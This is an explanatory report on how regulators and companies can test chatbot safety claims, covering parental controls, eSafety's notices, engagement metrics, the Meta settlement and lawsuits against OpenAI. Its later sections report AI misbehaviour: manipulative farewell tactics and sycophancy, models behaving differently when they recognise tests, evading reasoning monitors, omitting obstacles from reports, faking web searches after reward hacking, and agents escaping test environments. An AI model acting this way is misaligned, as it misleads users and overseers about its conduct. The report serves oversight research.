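Few parents may link their accounts to their teenagers'. In January 2024 Snap's chief executive told the US Senate that about 400,000 of Snapchat's 20 million American teenage users, or 2%, had accounts linked to a parent's. If a chatbot had the same uptake and its alerts worked 90% of the time, alerts would reach the parents of 1.8% of teenagers in crisis, assuming that teenagers with linked accounts were typical. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, it did not say how many families had linked accounts.

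Many parents don't know to use parental controls because they don't know their teenagers use chatbots. Torney testified that about seven in ten teenagers used AI chatbots but only 37% of their parents knew. A product's design can make this worse. Character.AI offered parents a weekly email showing how long a teenager had spent on the service and with which characters. ParentsTogether Action found that account setup didn't include this option, so the teenager had to find it separately and enter a parent's email address.

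A company can show where families drop out by counting the teenage accounts, the parents invited, the accounts linked and the links still active after three months. It should also report how many alerts it sent, how many of them parents opened, how long the alerts took to arrive and how many were mistaken. OpenAI sends safety notifications to linked parents in limited high-risk situations, and in August it said it was adding alerts about eating disorders. Clinicians should review a sample of alerts, since an alert can put a child in danger if the parent is hurting them.

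The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing OpenAI's web page on parental controls. According to KRDO, the state alleges that free ChatGPT has no age verification and that OpenAI doesn't require children to link their accounts to a parent's. OpenAI points to its age prediction and to the more protective version it gives users when it is unsure of their age. Both descriptions can be true, because predicting an age is not the same as verifying it. Data on how many children the predictor fails to identify would be more useful to a judge than either description.

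### Australia's notices to companion providers

On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent legal notices requiring the companies behind the companion chatbots Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi to explain how they had protected children between 1 July and 30 September. eSafety said companies could face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day for failing to comply. It published a summary in March 2026, according to its *Responses to transparency notices*. The full results are in its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

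| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust age checks | No | No | No | No |
| Directed users to help after detecting self-harm in their messages | Yes | No | No | No |
| Share of models with no check on users' messages for self-harm | 0% | 22% | 100% | 50% |
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed user reports about self-harm | 642 | 28 | No specific rule | 2 |
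| Later change in Australia | Ended under-18 chat | Ended free chat | Withdrew | Promised more age checks |

The reports of self-harm are a poor way to compare the companies because Character.AI was much more popular with Australian children than the others, and Chub AI had no specific rule against self-harm content under which users could report it.

eSafety did not test the companies' claims, and its own report shows why that matters. It lists Chai among the companies that didn't direct users to help. Yet Chai said that when it detected an intention to self-harm, a different model replied with "resources and de-escalation". The two statements may refer to different dates or to different ideas of what counts as help. A few test conversations or a sample of logs would probably settle it.

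The regulator also asked for the error rate of each detection tool. Chub AI had none, Nomi had stopped recording some of its rates or did not know them, and Chai answered "high", "medium" or "low". Character.AI said it measured precision and recall instead, which are better measures for rare events. If one message in 1,000 concerns self-harm, a tool that never flags anything has an error rate of only 0.1%.

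The survey of 1,950 children provides some evidence that doesn't depend on the companies. Five per cent of children had used a chatbot app intended for adults. Of those who had used any chatbot, 3% said one had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. That would be roughly 60,000 children across Australia, though the survey can't show what the chatbots wrote.

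eSafety welcomed the changes the companies made after receiving the notices. It counts Chub AI's withdrawal among them, but its report dates that withdrawal to 1 October, two weeks before the notices went out, so the notice itself can't have caused it. A withdrawal may not keep children out either. Before leaving, Chub AI had told Australians who searched for some restricted characters, "Please use a VPN", a tool that can hide a user's location.

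Australia has since made its rules stricter. Codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to provide crisis information and either to prevent sexually explicit content or to use appropriate age checks. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million per breach. In November Parliament passed a law creating a "digital duty of care", according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). The lower house had amended the bill to cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports. A provider may therefore need evidence about emotional dependence as well as sexual content and self-harm.

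### Older users and adults in crisis

The attorneys general wrote that chatbots had harmed "the elderly, and those with mental illness", as well as people with no earlier vulnerability. They mentioned the death of a 76-year-old man, citing a Reuters report that a Meta chatbot had invited him to New York. They also mentioned an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself. But none of their sixteen requests is specifically about older people, while three are specifically about children or child accounts. The FTC's age groups don't single out older people either.

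A random sample of conversations may include too few from older users to show whether they are protected. If 3% of users are over 75, a random sample of 3,000 conversations will include only about 90 from them. Finding no harmful replies in those 90 would show only that the rate of harmful replies to this group is probably below about 3.3%. The company should take a separate, larger sample from this group and look for problems that may affect them more, such as a chatbot that claims to be a real person, proposes a meeting or gives wrong advice about medicines.

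Age predictors designed to separate minors from adults won't identify adults who are frail or confused. Payment records and voluntary surveys can help, but guessing which adults are vulnerable would create very sensitive data. For many risks, it's simpler to protect everyone. For example, if the chatbot never tells any user that it is human, the company doesn't need to know which users are elderly. The company can test this safeguard with staged conversations in which the user seems confused about the date, repeats questions or asks for the chatbot's address.

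Adults in crisis are harder to identify in advance, because a bereavement or a few nights without sleep can put anyone in crisis. The company has to detect the crisis from the conversation, and it usually can't alert a parent. OpenAI said in June 2026 that ChatGPT directs people in difficulty to real-world resources and "trusted human contacts" (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). To support a claim like that, a company could report how many adults showed signs of a crisis, how many saw a suitable resource, and how many had a contact they had agreed to involve. It could also send users a short survey a few weeks later, but those in the worst condition may be the least likely to reply.

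## Showing what the product is designed to maximise

A chatbot can handle every crisis well and still keep people talking longer than they want to. Regulators therefore ask how a company makes money, what it has done to lengthen conversations and how long people stay. The first subject listed for study in the FTC's 2025 order is how companies "monetize user engagement".

### What the FTC asks about money and growth

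Specification 7(d) requires the company behind the "safe for teens" chatbot to describe every way it makes or plans to make money from the product, including subscriptions, advertising, in-app purchases and user data. The company must also disclose any link it has drawn between income and measures of use, and hand over documents such as data analyses and business plans. For example, if it has found that people who chat for more than 40 minutes a day are three times as likely to subscribe, it must disclose that finding.

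In Specification 7(e), the regulator asks for monthly revenue and profit, with revenue divided by source and age group. If teenagers brought in 5% of revenue in January and 15% in June, the regulator would want to know what the company changed in between.

Specification 7(f) covers plans to gain or keep users, or to make their chats materially longer or more frequent. It includes investor presentations, where a company may boast about figures that it plays down to parents. A slide promising to raise daily use from 20 minutes to 40 would be strong evidence of intent, especially alongside the finding about subscriptions.

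Specification 7(g) covers features and practices that "are designed to, or did or are likely to" have these effects, so a company can't leave out a feature because it had another purpose. If the company added memory to save users from repeating themselves, and chats then became 12% longer, it should list memory. An honest list will be long, since people tend to use a product more when it improves. For each feature, the company should give its original reason, the results it measured and any sign that users were worse off.

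### How an average can hide heavy use

Specification 8 calls for monthly counts of users and subscribers, and for the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of five measures of use: chat sessions per day, minutes per session, minutes per day, minutes per month and the number of characters each user has talked to. The 95th percentile is the level that 95% of users don't exceed. These measures produce 15 figures a month for each group of users. With four age groups and a total for everyone, one product would need 3,450 figures for the 46 months up to October 2025.

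The specification does not require averages, such as OpenAI's figure of under 15 minutes a day for teenagers. OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use, published on 7 October 2026, gave that figure and also found that fewer than 2% of them chat for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

This invented group of 1,000 teenagers would fit both statements.

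| Teenagers | Minutes each per day | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3 | 1,800 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 140 | 25 | 3,500 |
| 45 | 80 | 3,600 |
| 15 | 240 | 3,600 |
| **1,000** | **14.5 on average** | **14,500** |

The median is 3 minutes, the 75th percentile is 10 and the 95th is 80. A regulator can learn far more from these figures than from the average, but they don't show the 15 teenagers who spend four hours a day with the chatbot and account for a quarter of all the time. A regulator should also ask for the 99th percentile, which is 240 minutes here. Even 1% of ChatGPT's users under 18 would be about a million people.

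The company also has to explain how it counts. A teenager who chats for 35 minutes on three days a week averages 15 minutes a day across the week, but 35 on the days they use the product. If the company counts everyone with an account, including people who never open the app, median daily use could be zero. The FTC asks each company how it defines a chat session because the definition can change the result. If a session ends after ten idle minutes, a four-hour chat interrupted by dinner becomes two shorter sessions, and the teenager may not count as chatting for three hours straight.

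Surveys provide a rough outside check. A Pew Research Center survey found that 16% of American teenagers use chatbots several times a day or almost constantly, according to Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots*. The survey measured how often they use chatbots, not for how long, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's average, but it suggests that use is very uneven.

### Evidence of what the company wanted

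The FTC can win an unfairness case without proving that a company meant to keep people talking. Intent matters more if the company has told the public that it doesn't try to maximise time spent, or if unethical conduct is still a factor under a state's law. Evidence of intent can also help a regulator decide whether a feature is a dark pattern, a design that steers users against their own interests.

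A product's training objectives can show what it is designed to maximise. If a company rewards its model for longer conversations, the model will learn to prolong them. A company can get a similar result without meaning to, because users' ratings can reward flattery, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update in April 2025. The absence of a signal called "time spent" therefore proves little, and the regulator should ask for each reward signal, its weight and what happened to the length of chats after every change.

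Launch criteria show which results could stop a release. A company might require daily minutes of use to rise by 2% but record users' complaints about overuse "for information only". A written policy that puts wellbeing first would then be weak evidence of what the product is designed to maximise.

The most informative records are A/B tests in which longer use conflicted with users' interests. One example could be a test of a version that ends every reply with a question.

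| Result | Old version | Version with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per day | 11 | 13 |
| Users who say they got what they came for | 71% | 71% |
| Users who say they stayed longer than they meant to | 12% | 19% |

If the company released the new version, a regulator could reasonably infer that it valued the extra two minutes more than the complaints. The test would be among the company's best evidence if it rejected the new version. Specification 19 covers such research, and for each study the company must give the dates, the people responsible, the number and ages of the participants, the methods, the findings and any recommendations. The company will need to explain any recommendation it did not follow.

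Internal messages can show reasons that a test report leaves out. A junior engineer's joke about a feature "hooking" teenagers is weak evidence of company policy by itself. It would be much stronger evidence if a manager replied with a target and the team then built the feature.

### Testing break reminders

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* said that teenagers who spend extended time in ChatGPT would get more frequent break reminders. OpenAI reported in October that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of their conversations where a reminder appeared.

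This is weak evidence that the reminders work, because many of those users might have stopped anyway. The company could test this by withholding the reminder from a random half of long conversations. If 48% of users stopped within five minutes with a reminder and 41% without one, the reminder's effect would be 7 percentage points. The company should also compare total minutes for the rest of the day, since a teenager who takes a break may come back.

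Counting conversations can also hide the users who most need a break. Suppose 100 teenagers each get one reminder and 80 of them stop. Another ten teenagers get ten reminders each and stop after only 20 of those 100 reminders. Half of all reminders work, but the heaviest users ignore 80% of theirs. The company should report results by user as well as by conversation, with separate figures for the top few per cent.

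### What companion apps say when users leave

Time spent after a user says goodbye is easier to interpret than total time, because the user has already said they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps, including Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Talkie, respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified the chatbot's reply.

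A study of 1,200 users' farewells to AI characters found that the character responded with one of six manipulative tactics 37% of the time. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), while others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a new selfie. In some, the character acted as though it were physically holding the user back.

The Harvard-led team then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity explained the increase rather than enjoyment, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that people stay because they find the product valuable. The tactics also made participants more likely to say they would stop using the app and to think the company could face legal liability, so a company that increases engagement this way could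 later lose customers.

"Up to 14 times" is the largest effect, and it is hard to interpret without a baseline. If people normally send 0.2 messages after saying goodbye, 14 times as many is still fewer than three. Many users also leave without saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellbeing app, though the share rose above half in the most engaged conversations. A test of goodbye messages therefore misses most chats but covers a larger share of the long ones, where the concern is greatest.

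The study shows what the chatbots did but not why. A developer might have written an instruction to delay departing users, or the model might have learned to do this from fiction or from users' ratings. System prompts, character descriptions and training examples could show which. To measure the effect in its own product, a company could take a random sample of real farewells, label the replies, and report how many users stayed and for how long. It could then give a random half of users a plain "Goodbye, take care" and compare the two groups.

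### Use, loneliness and dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies in 2025 on whether heavy use is associated with worse wellbeing. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to find signs of emotional involvement, such as seeking support or expressing affection. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months and collected 4,076 survey responses.

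Most users in the study had fairly neutral or practical conversations, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Heavy voice users were slightly more likely than a random sample of voice users to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did. The survey was voluntary and appeared on the website, but voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey could easily have missed some of the most attached users.

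In the companion study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

People given the engaging voice spent 6.16 minutes a day with the chatbot, 42% more than the 4.35 minutes spent by people given text. This is good evidence that a design choice can lengthen use, because the researchers assigned the designs at random.

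The researchers did not choose how long people chatted, so the trial is much weaker evidence about the effects of time. The table gives the regression coefficients for daily use. Each is the difference in final score associated with one extra unit of time, adjusted for the person's starting score.

| Outcome | Scale | Coefficient for daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | 0.03 |
| Time and contact with other people | 0–5 | −0.05 |
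| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | 0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | 0.04 |

All four results suggest that heavier users were worse off. But someone whose relationship ended during the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more as a result, and adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't remove that effect. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they couldn't rule out causes such as the holidays. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues did include such a group, and people with the sycophantic chatbot spent no less time with others.

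The MIT trial also found that, for the same amount of daily use, people with the engaging voice were less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. A company might cite this result, but the comparison holds time constant even though the voice made people chat for longer. If longer use increases dependence, the comparison leaves out part of the voice's effect. A regulator should also ask for the difference between the groups without adjusting for time spent.

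The trial also provides little evidence about extreme use, such as a teenager spending four hours a day on the product, because its heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day.

### Does long use show harm or usefulness?

Companies argue that people spend time with a chatbot because it helps them. Levy reported that, according to OpenAI, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. Fang and colleagues caution that high use alone can't explain how people fare. They point to research on video games in which intensely involved players did better than lonely people who played more casually.

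The states and other critics reply that the worst cases involve very long use, and that companies profit from long use. In both OpenAI studies, heavy use was associated with dependence, which supports their concern but doesn't show which came first.

The "nine in ten" figure doesn't show what the product is designed to maximise, because it counts teenagers rather than minutes. A boy who spends ten minutes on homework and three hours in a romantic role-play could be one of the nine. A better answer would break down minutes by purpose, with separate figures for the heaviest 1% of users. It would also include the time of day, since an hour of any use at 3 a.m. on a school night is harder to defend than an hour of chemistry at 5 p.m.

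The best test is for the company to remove a feature that prolongs chats, such as the question at the end of every reply, for a random half of adult users. If those users spend 20% less time on the product but learn as much as the other half, sleep better and don't miss the feature, the lost minutes were worth little to them. If they complain that they can't finish their work, the feature was useful. This test doesn't require agreement beforehand on how many minutes are too many.

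### What settled the states' cases against Meta

The closest comparison is the states' litigation over Facebook and Instagram, which also concerned products that allegedly hold children's attention. According to a court order on FindLaw, the states alleged that Meta used features it knew were harmful to young users, concealed what it knew from the public, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. When an allegation concerns what a company knew, the company's internal research becomes central to the case.

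California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that jurors heard in the first week from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and from current and former employees. Those employees had helped design the platforms and study how teenagers used tools meant to reduce problematic use. A chatbot company should expect similar questions about its break reminders. If its own researchers found that the reminders hardly worked, the company would struggle to present them as a safeguard.

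The jury never decided what the evidence proved, because Meta settled on 26 August, without admitting wrongdoing and before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). James Steyer of Common Sense Media credited the settlement to "devastating evidence" from the trial and pending legislation in California (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The financial risk may have mattered as much, since the four states were expected to seek close to $200 billion in civil penalties (Reuters, 2026, *Meta agrees to pay $18 billion to settle US lawsuits*).

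Court approval of the agreement does not show that Meta's features harmed anyone, because the judge does not have to make that finding. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), the parties told the court that the test is whether the agreement is "fair, reasonable and equitable" and lawful.

The main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion. A separate deal with Texas brings the total to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). About $12.2 billion of the main agreement is guaranteed, and the rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms and payments.

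The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes to Meta's products. The table pairs some of these changes with the most similar chatbot features.

| Meta's term for users under 18 | Nearest chatbot feature | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit unless a parent lifts it | Break reminders or a time limit | Daily minutes at the 95th and 99th percentiles, before and after |
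| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent allows it | Quiet hours | Share of teenagers' minutes that fall at night |
| No notifications at night or during school, by default | Messages that bring users back | Messages sent and chats resumed, by hour |
| Option of a feed without personalisation | Option to switch off memory | Length of chats with and without memory |

Default settings make a large difference. Meta's night block applies unless a parent lifts it, whereas ChatGPT's quiet hours apply only if a parent with a linked account sets them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*.

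The limits are poor evidence of how much use is safe, because they came from bargaining. Some observers doubt that a court or legislature could constitutionally have imposed them. If Meta's rivals agree to similar terms, its daily limit will fall from two hours to one, although nothing about teenagers will have changed. Under its later settlement with Alabama, TikTok will pay $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle (Keller, 2026, *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*). Some terms of that settlement copy Meta's word for word.

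### How far the Meta cases apply to chatbots

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 make a similar argument. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states present the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Sycophancy alone doesn't prove that, since a company can produce it by accident and users don't always enjoy it. The states' case would be much stronger with a document showing that OpenAI expected flattery to lengthen chats and wanted that result.

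Evidence from A/B tests, growth plans and research on safety tools is as relevant to a chatbot as to Instagram. Evidence about specific features is less relevant, since most chatbots have no like counts or endless feed. Even Meta's settlement doesn't cover infinite scroll, as Jennifer King of Stanford pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix.

Business models can also differ. Meta sells advertising, so an extra hour on Instagram usually means more advertisements and more income. A chatbot company that charges a flat $20 a month earns nothing directly from a subscriber's extra hour and has to pay for the computing. It could therefore argue that it has no reason to prolong chats. That argument would fail if the company's own analysis showed heavy users were more likely to renew, or if it sold advertising or charged by the message. The answers to specification 7(d) would show whether any of these conditions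 applied.

More evidence may come from the cases Meta did not settle. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts remain open, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* notes that the agreement also preserves claims from state investigations named in a letter from Colorado's attorney general. A verdict in an individual's case could show how a jury weighs a company's internal research against everything else in a teenager's life, a question the states' settlement left undecided.

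## Checking published commitments against production behaviour

Meta's internal research mattered because the states could compare it with what the company had told the public. AI companies have told the public far more about how their products should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are both behaviour specifications, which are companies' published accounts of how their models should behave. Companies also publish system cards, safety pages, guides for parents and advertisements, so a large company may have made hundreds of statements that a regulator could check.

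### Turning a statement into a test

The company should first collect its statements from all these places, its executives' statements in interviews, and the chatbot's statements about itself. The Florida Attorney General repeats an allegation from a private lawsuit that ChatGPT told a man it would alert the authorities if he gave specific plans for an imminent suicide, but then did not. A user could rely on such an assurance even if no safety page contained it.

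Each statement needs a dated copy because companies edit their websites. Florida notes that OpenAI used to describe ChatGPT's memory as making it "more helpful as you chat" and has since changed the wording.

The next step is to sort the statements by what would prove them wrong.

| Type | Example | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | OpenAI will remove deleted chats within 30 days | A deleted chat still on its systems on day 31, with no exception that applies |
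| Factual claim | Teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT | OpenAI's own usage records |
| Aim | Safety is "core to our mission" | Evidence that the company wasn't trying |

A product's bad replies are weak evidence that the company lacked the aim it stated, since a company can try hard and fail. Florida disputes a parental controls page that, according to News From The States, reads "Built with safety in mind". The state's answer is "Not so." Evidence of how the company decided to release the product, and which safeguards it rejected, would support Florida's claim better than a shocking transcript.

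Promises and factual claims can usually be rewritten as testable sentences. Each should name the product, the users, the behaviour and the length of conversation it covers. "Safe for teens" would need dozens of these sentences. Suppose the company behind that chatbot also tells parents that the teen version won't pretend to have feelings, a commitment similar to one OpenAI has made for ChatGPT for Teens. The results in this table are invented.

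| Step | Entry in the company's file |
|---|---|
| Statement | "In the teen version, our chatbot won't pretend to have feelings" (parent guide, 3 March 2026) |
| Type | Factual claim, which parents may also read as a promise |
| Testable sentence | On accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17, no reply says or implies that the chatbot has feelings, in conversations of up to 100 turns |
| Borderline cases | "Happy to help" doesn't count, but "I was lonely without you" does |
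| Staged test | 300 conversations of 5 turns and 300 of 100 turns, on the live product with memory on |
| Result | Failures in 3 short conversations (1%) and 24 long ones (8%) |
| Same scripts on adult accounts | Failures in 30 short conversations (10%) and 36 long ones (12%) |
| Production check | 9 failures in a random sample of 5,000 teenagers' conversations (0.18%, 95% interval 0.08% to 0.34%) |
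| Gap | "Won't" is too strong, and the safeguard does much less in long conversations |
| Action | Correct the guide now, fix long conversations, then test again |

A comparison with adult accounts shows that the teen safeguard prevents 90% of failures in short conversations but only a third in long ones. The company should report both the 8% and the 0.18%. The 8% overstates how often teenagers encounter the behaviour, because the scripts deliberately provoke it. The 0.18% seems small, but if teenagers have two million conversations a month, it would mean 3,600 of them.

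A regulator can carry out every step except the production check, which requires the company's logs. If the product's behaviour doesn't match the published statement, the company can change either one. It should record the date of the change, because a guide corrected in June was still inaccurate for parents who read it in March.

### How closely models follow their makers' specifications

Researchers have automated much of this procedure. For *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues took more than 100 statements from developers' specifications, generated prompts to test each one and had AI models judge the replies. They tested 16 models from six developers and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. They used each developer's own models as judges because they reasoned that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when judged by another model from the same developer.

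This result shows that publishing a rule isn't good evidence that the model follows it. It isn't a failure rate for real use, because the prompts target the rules.

Some failures come from the specification itself. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote scenarios that set two legitimate values against each other, such as a business's profits and fairness to its customers. They gave these to 12 leading models and found more than 70,000 scenarios where the models' answers diverged sharply. Frequent violations of OpenAI's Model Spec were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with one another. A company can therefore find its unclear rules with little effort by looking for questions on which its models disagree.

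The three AI judges in that study agreed only moderately about which replies complied (kappa 0.42). A company and a regulator could therefore test the same model honestly and report quite different compliance rates, so each should publish its judging instructions and a sample of the disputed replies. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the studies' methods are now more useful than their percentages.

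Companies also run their own compliance tests. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its maker intends. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Publishing failures like these makes a company's favourable results more believable.

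Tests may also leave some sentences of a specification uncovered, as happened with sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. If a specification contains 150 testable sentences and the system card reports on 40, a compliance rate of 99% is no evidence about the other 110. A list of the sentences, with the test for each or the word "none", would show which ones are untested.

### Why test results and production behaviour differ

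One reason to check behaviour in production is evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognises it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. Test prompts often look artificial. For example, a user may announce a crisis in the first line, in perfect grammar. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

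A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a chatbot gives unsuitable replies 1% of the time when it classifies a conversation as a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it classifies 80% of test conversations but only 1% of real ones as tests, it will fail about 1.8% of the time in tests and 5% in production. The company would report about a third of the true failure rate without acting dishonestly.

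OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was under evaluation, according to the model's November 2026 system card, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). An unchanged score on most alignment tests is therefore weaker evidence that the model's behaviour is unchanged. OpenAI also found that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Testers often look for evaluation awareness in that reasoning, so they may be missing some signs of it.

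None of this proves that GPT-6.2 Astra treats a distressed teenager worse in real use than in tests. Much of the concern about evaluation awareness comes from tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. There is less evidence about ordinary conversation. A company could check by running each script in two versions, one obviously artificial and one made to look like a real user's messages, with typing errors and changes of subject. If the chatbot fails 2% of the artificial versions and 6% of the realistic ones, the company should report the 6% figure.

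Production behaviour can also differ from published commitments in long conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. For example, a chatbot might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards. If OpenAI later made a safety claim without mentioning this problem, a regulator could cite the admission and ask why, and what the company had done about the problem in the meantime.

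System prompts also affect behaviour. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to leave obstacles unmentioned. The same model could therefore meet a commitment to honesty in one product but not in another.

The product may change after the test without announcement. A company or a regulator can detect this by running the same 200 scripted conversations every week. If the success rate drops from 98% to 94%, failures rise from 4 to about 12, which is just about enough to rule out chance. The testers should keep the scripts secret and replace some of them regularly, so that the developer can't train the model to pass.

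Having a new model write the next reply in real conversations addresses several of these problems, because the messages look real. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI researchers used this method and found a behaviour that nobody had written a test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web, because an error in training had rewarded superficial use of the tool. Test questions based on the Model Spec would probably have missed this.

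Production conversations can't cover situations that haven't happened yet, and a new feature has no past conversations to replay. Outside testers also don't have the logs. A regulator could ask the company to set aside a sealed random sample of conversations each month, so that the company can't choose them after it learns what the regulator wants to test.

### What Florida and eight other states have set against OpenAI's statements

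Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe, capable of complex tasks and adequately tested. The complaint quotes OpenAI's statements and then describes what ChatGPT allegedly did.

| OpenAI's message, as Florida describes it | What Florida sets against it | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
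| ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | Messages to Adam Raine, 16, before his suicide, and dangerous advice to researchers posing as teenagers | Chats quoted in a private lawsuit, and an outside test |
| ChatGPT can help people manage their health | The death of a Texas teenager, Sam Nelson, after alleged advice that kratom and Xanax were safe together, and a study in which AI didn't improve people's self-diagnosis | A private lawsuit and an experiment |
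| ChatGPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news, and lawyers fined for citing invented cases | A study of several chatbots, and court sanctions |
| Safety is core to OpenAI's mission | One week of safety testing for GPT-4o | Press reports and former employees' accounts |

Florida also treats some outputs as false statements in their own right. It alleges that ChatGPT's first-person pronouns and emotional language misrepresent it as having human characteristics. The state could prove most of this allegation from transcripts, without comparing them to an advertisement. It would be harder to show that "I" misleads a reasonable person who knows that ChatGPT is a program.

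Florida's complaint draws heavily on press reports, published studies and other people's lawsuits. The state says it knows about OpenAI's public statements directly, and it pleads everything else "upon information and belief", a standard legal phrase for allegations that the plaintiff believes but can't yet vouch for. This is normal at the start of a case, but it means the state has firmer evidence of what OpenAI said than of how its products behaved. It will need OpenAI's logs to establish how they behaved.

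Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The Washington Post found that ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no" in 47,000 conversations. People had shared these conversations publicly, so they may not be typical, and "yes" is often the right answer. A study of advice to distressed teenagers found that, 90% of the time, chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month. That figure covers several chatbots, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT did this.

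Other evidence is strong but concerns a single user. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chats of Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Adler found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

Raine died in April 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental controls that September, so his chats can't by themselves show that a later page about those controls was false. They could still help the state prove that OpenAI knew about a danger when it wrote the page. Florida similarly cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes, as proof of the company's knowledge. OpenAI could cite the same report as proof that it had told the public. Much would depend on whether ordinary users ever saw the report.

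Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They object to ChatGPT's sycophancy and allege that OpenAI misled consumers about the product's safety and failed to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The alleged outputs include dangerous medical advice, reinforcement of delusions and encouragement of self-harm.

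The comparison can be broad. Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, reports that the state's 73-page complaint also cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 for each violation that harmed an older or disabled person. To collect the second amount, the state would presumably need evidence about who those users were. The demands sent to AI companies have rarely asked for this evidence.

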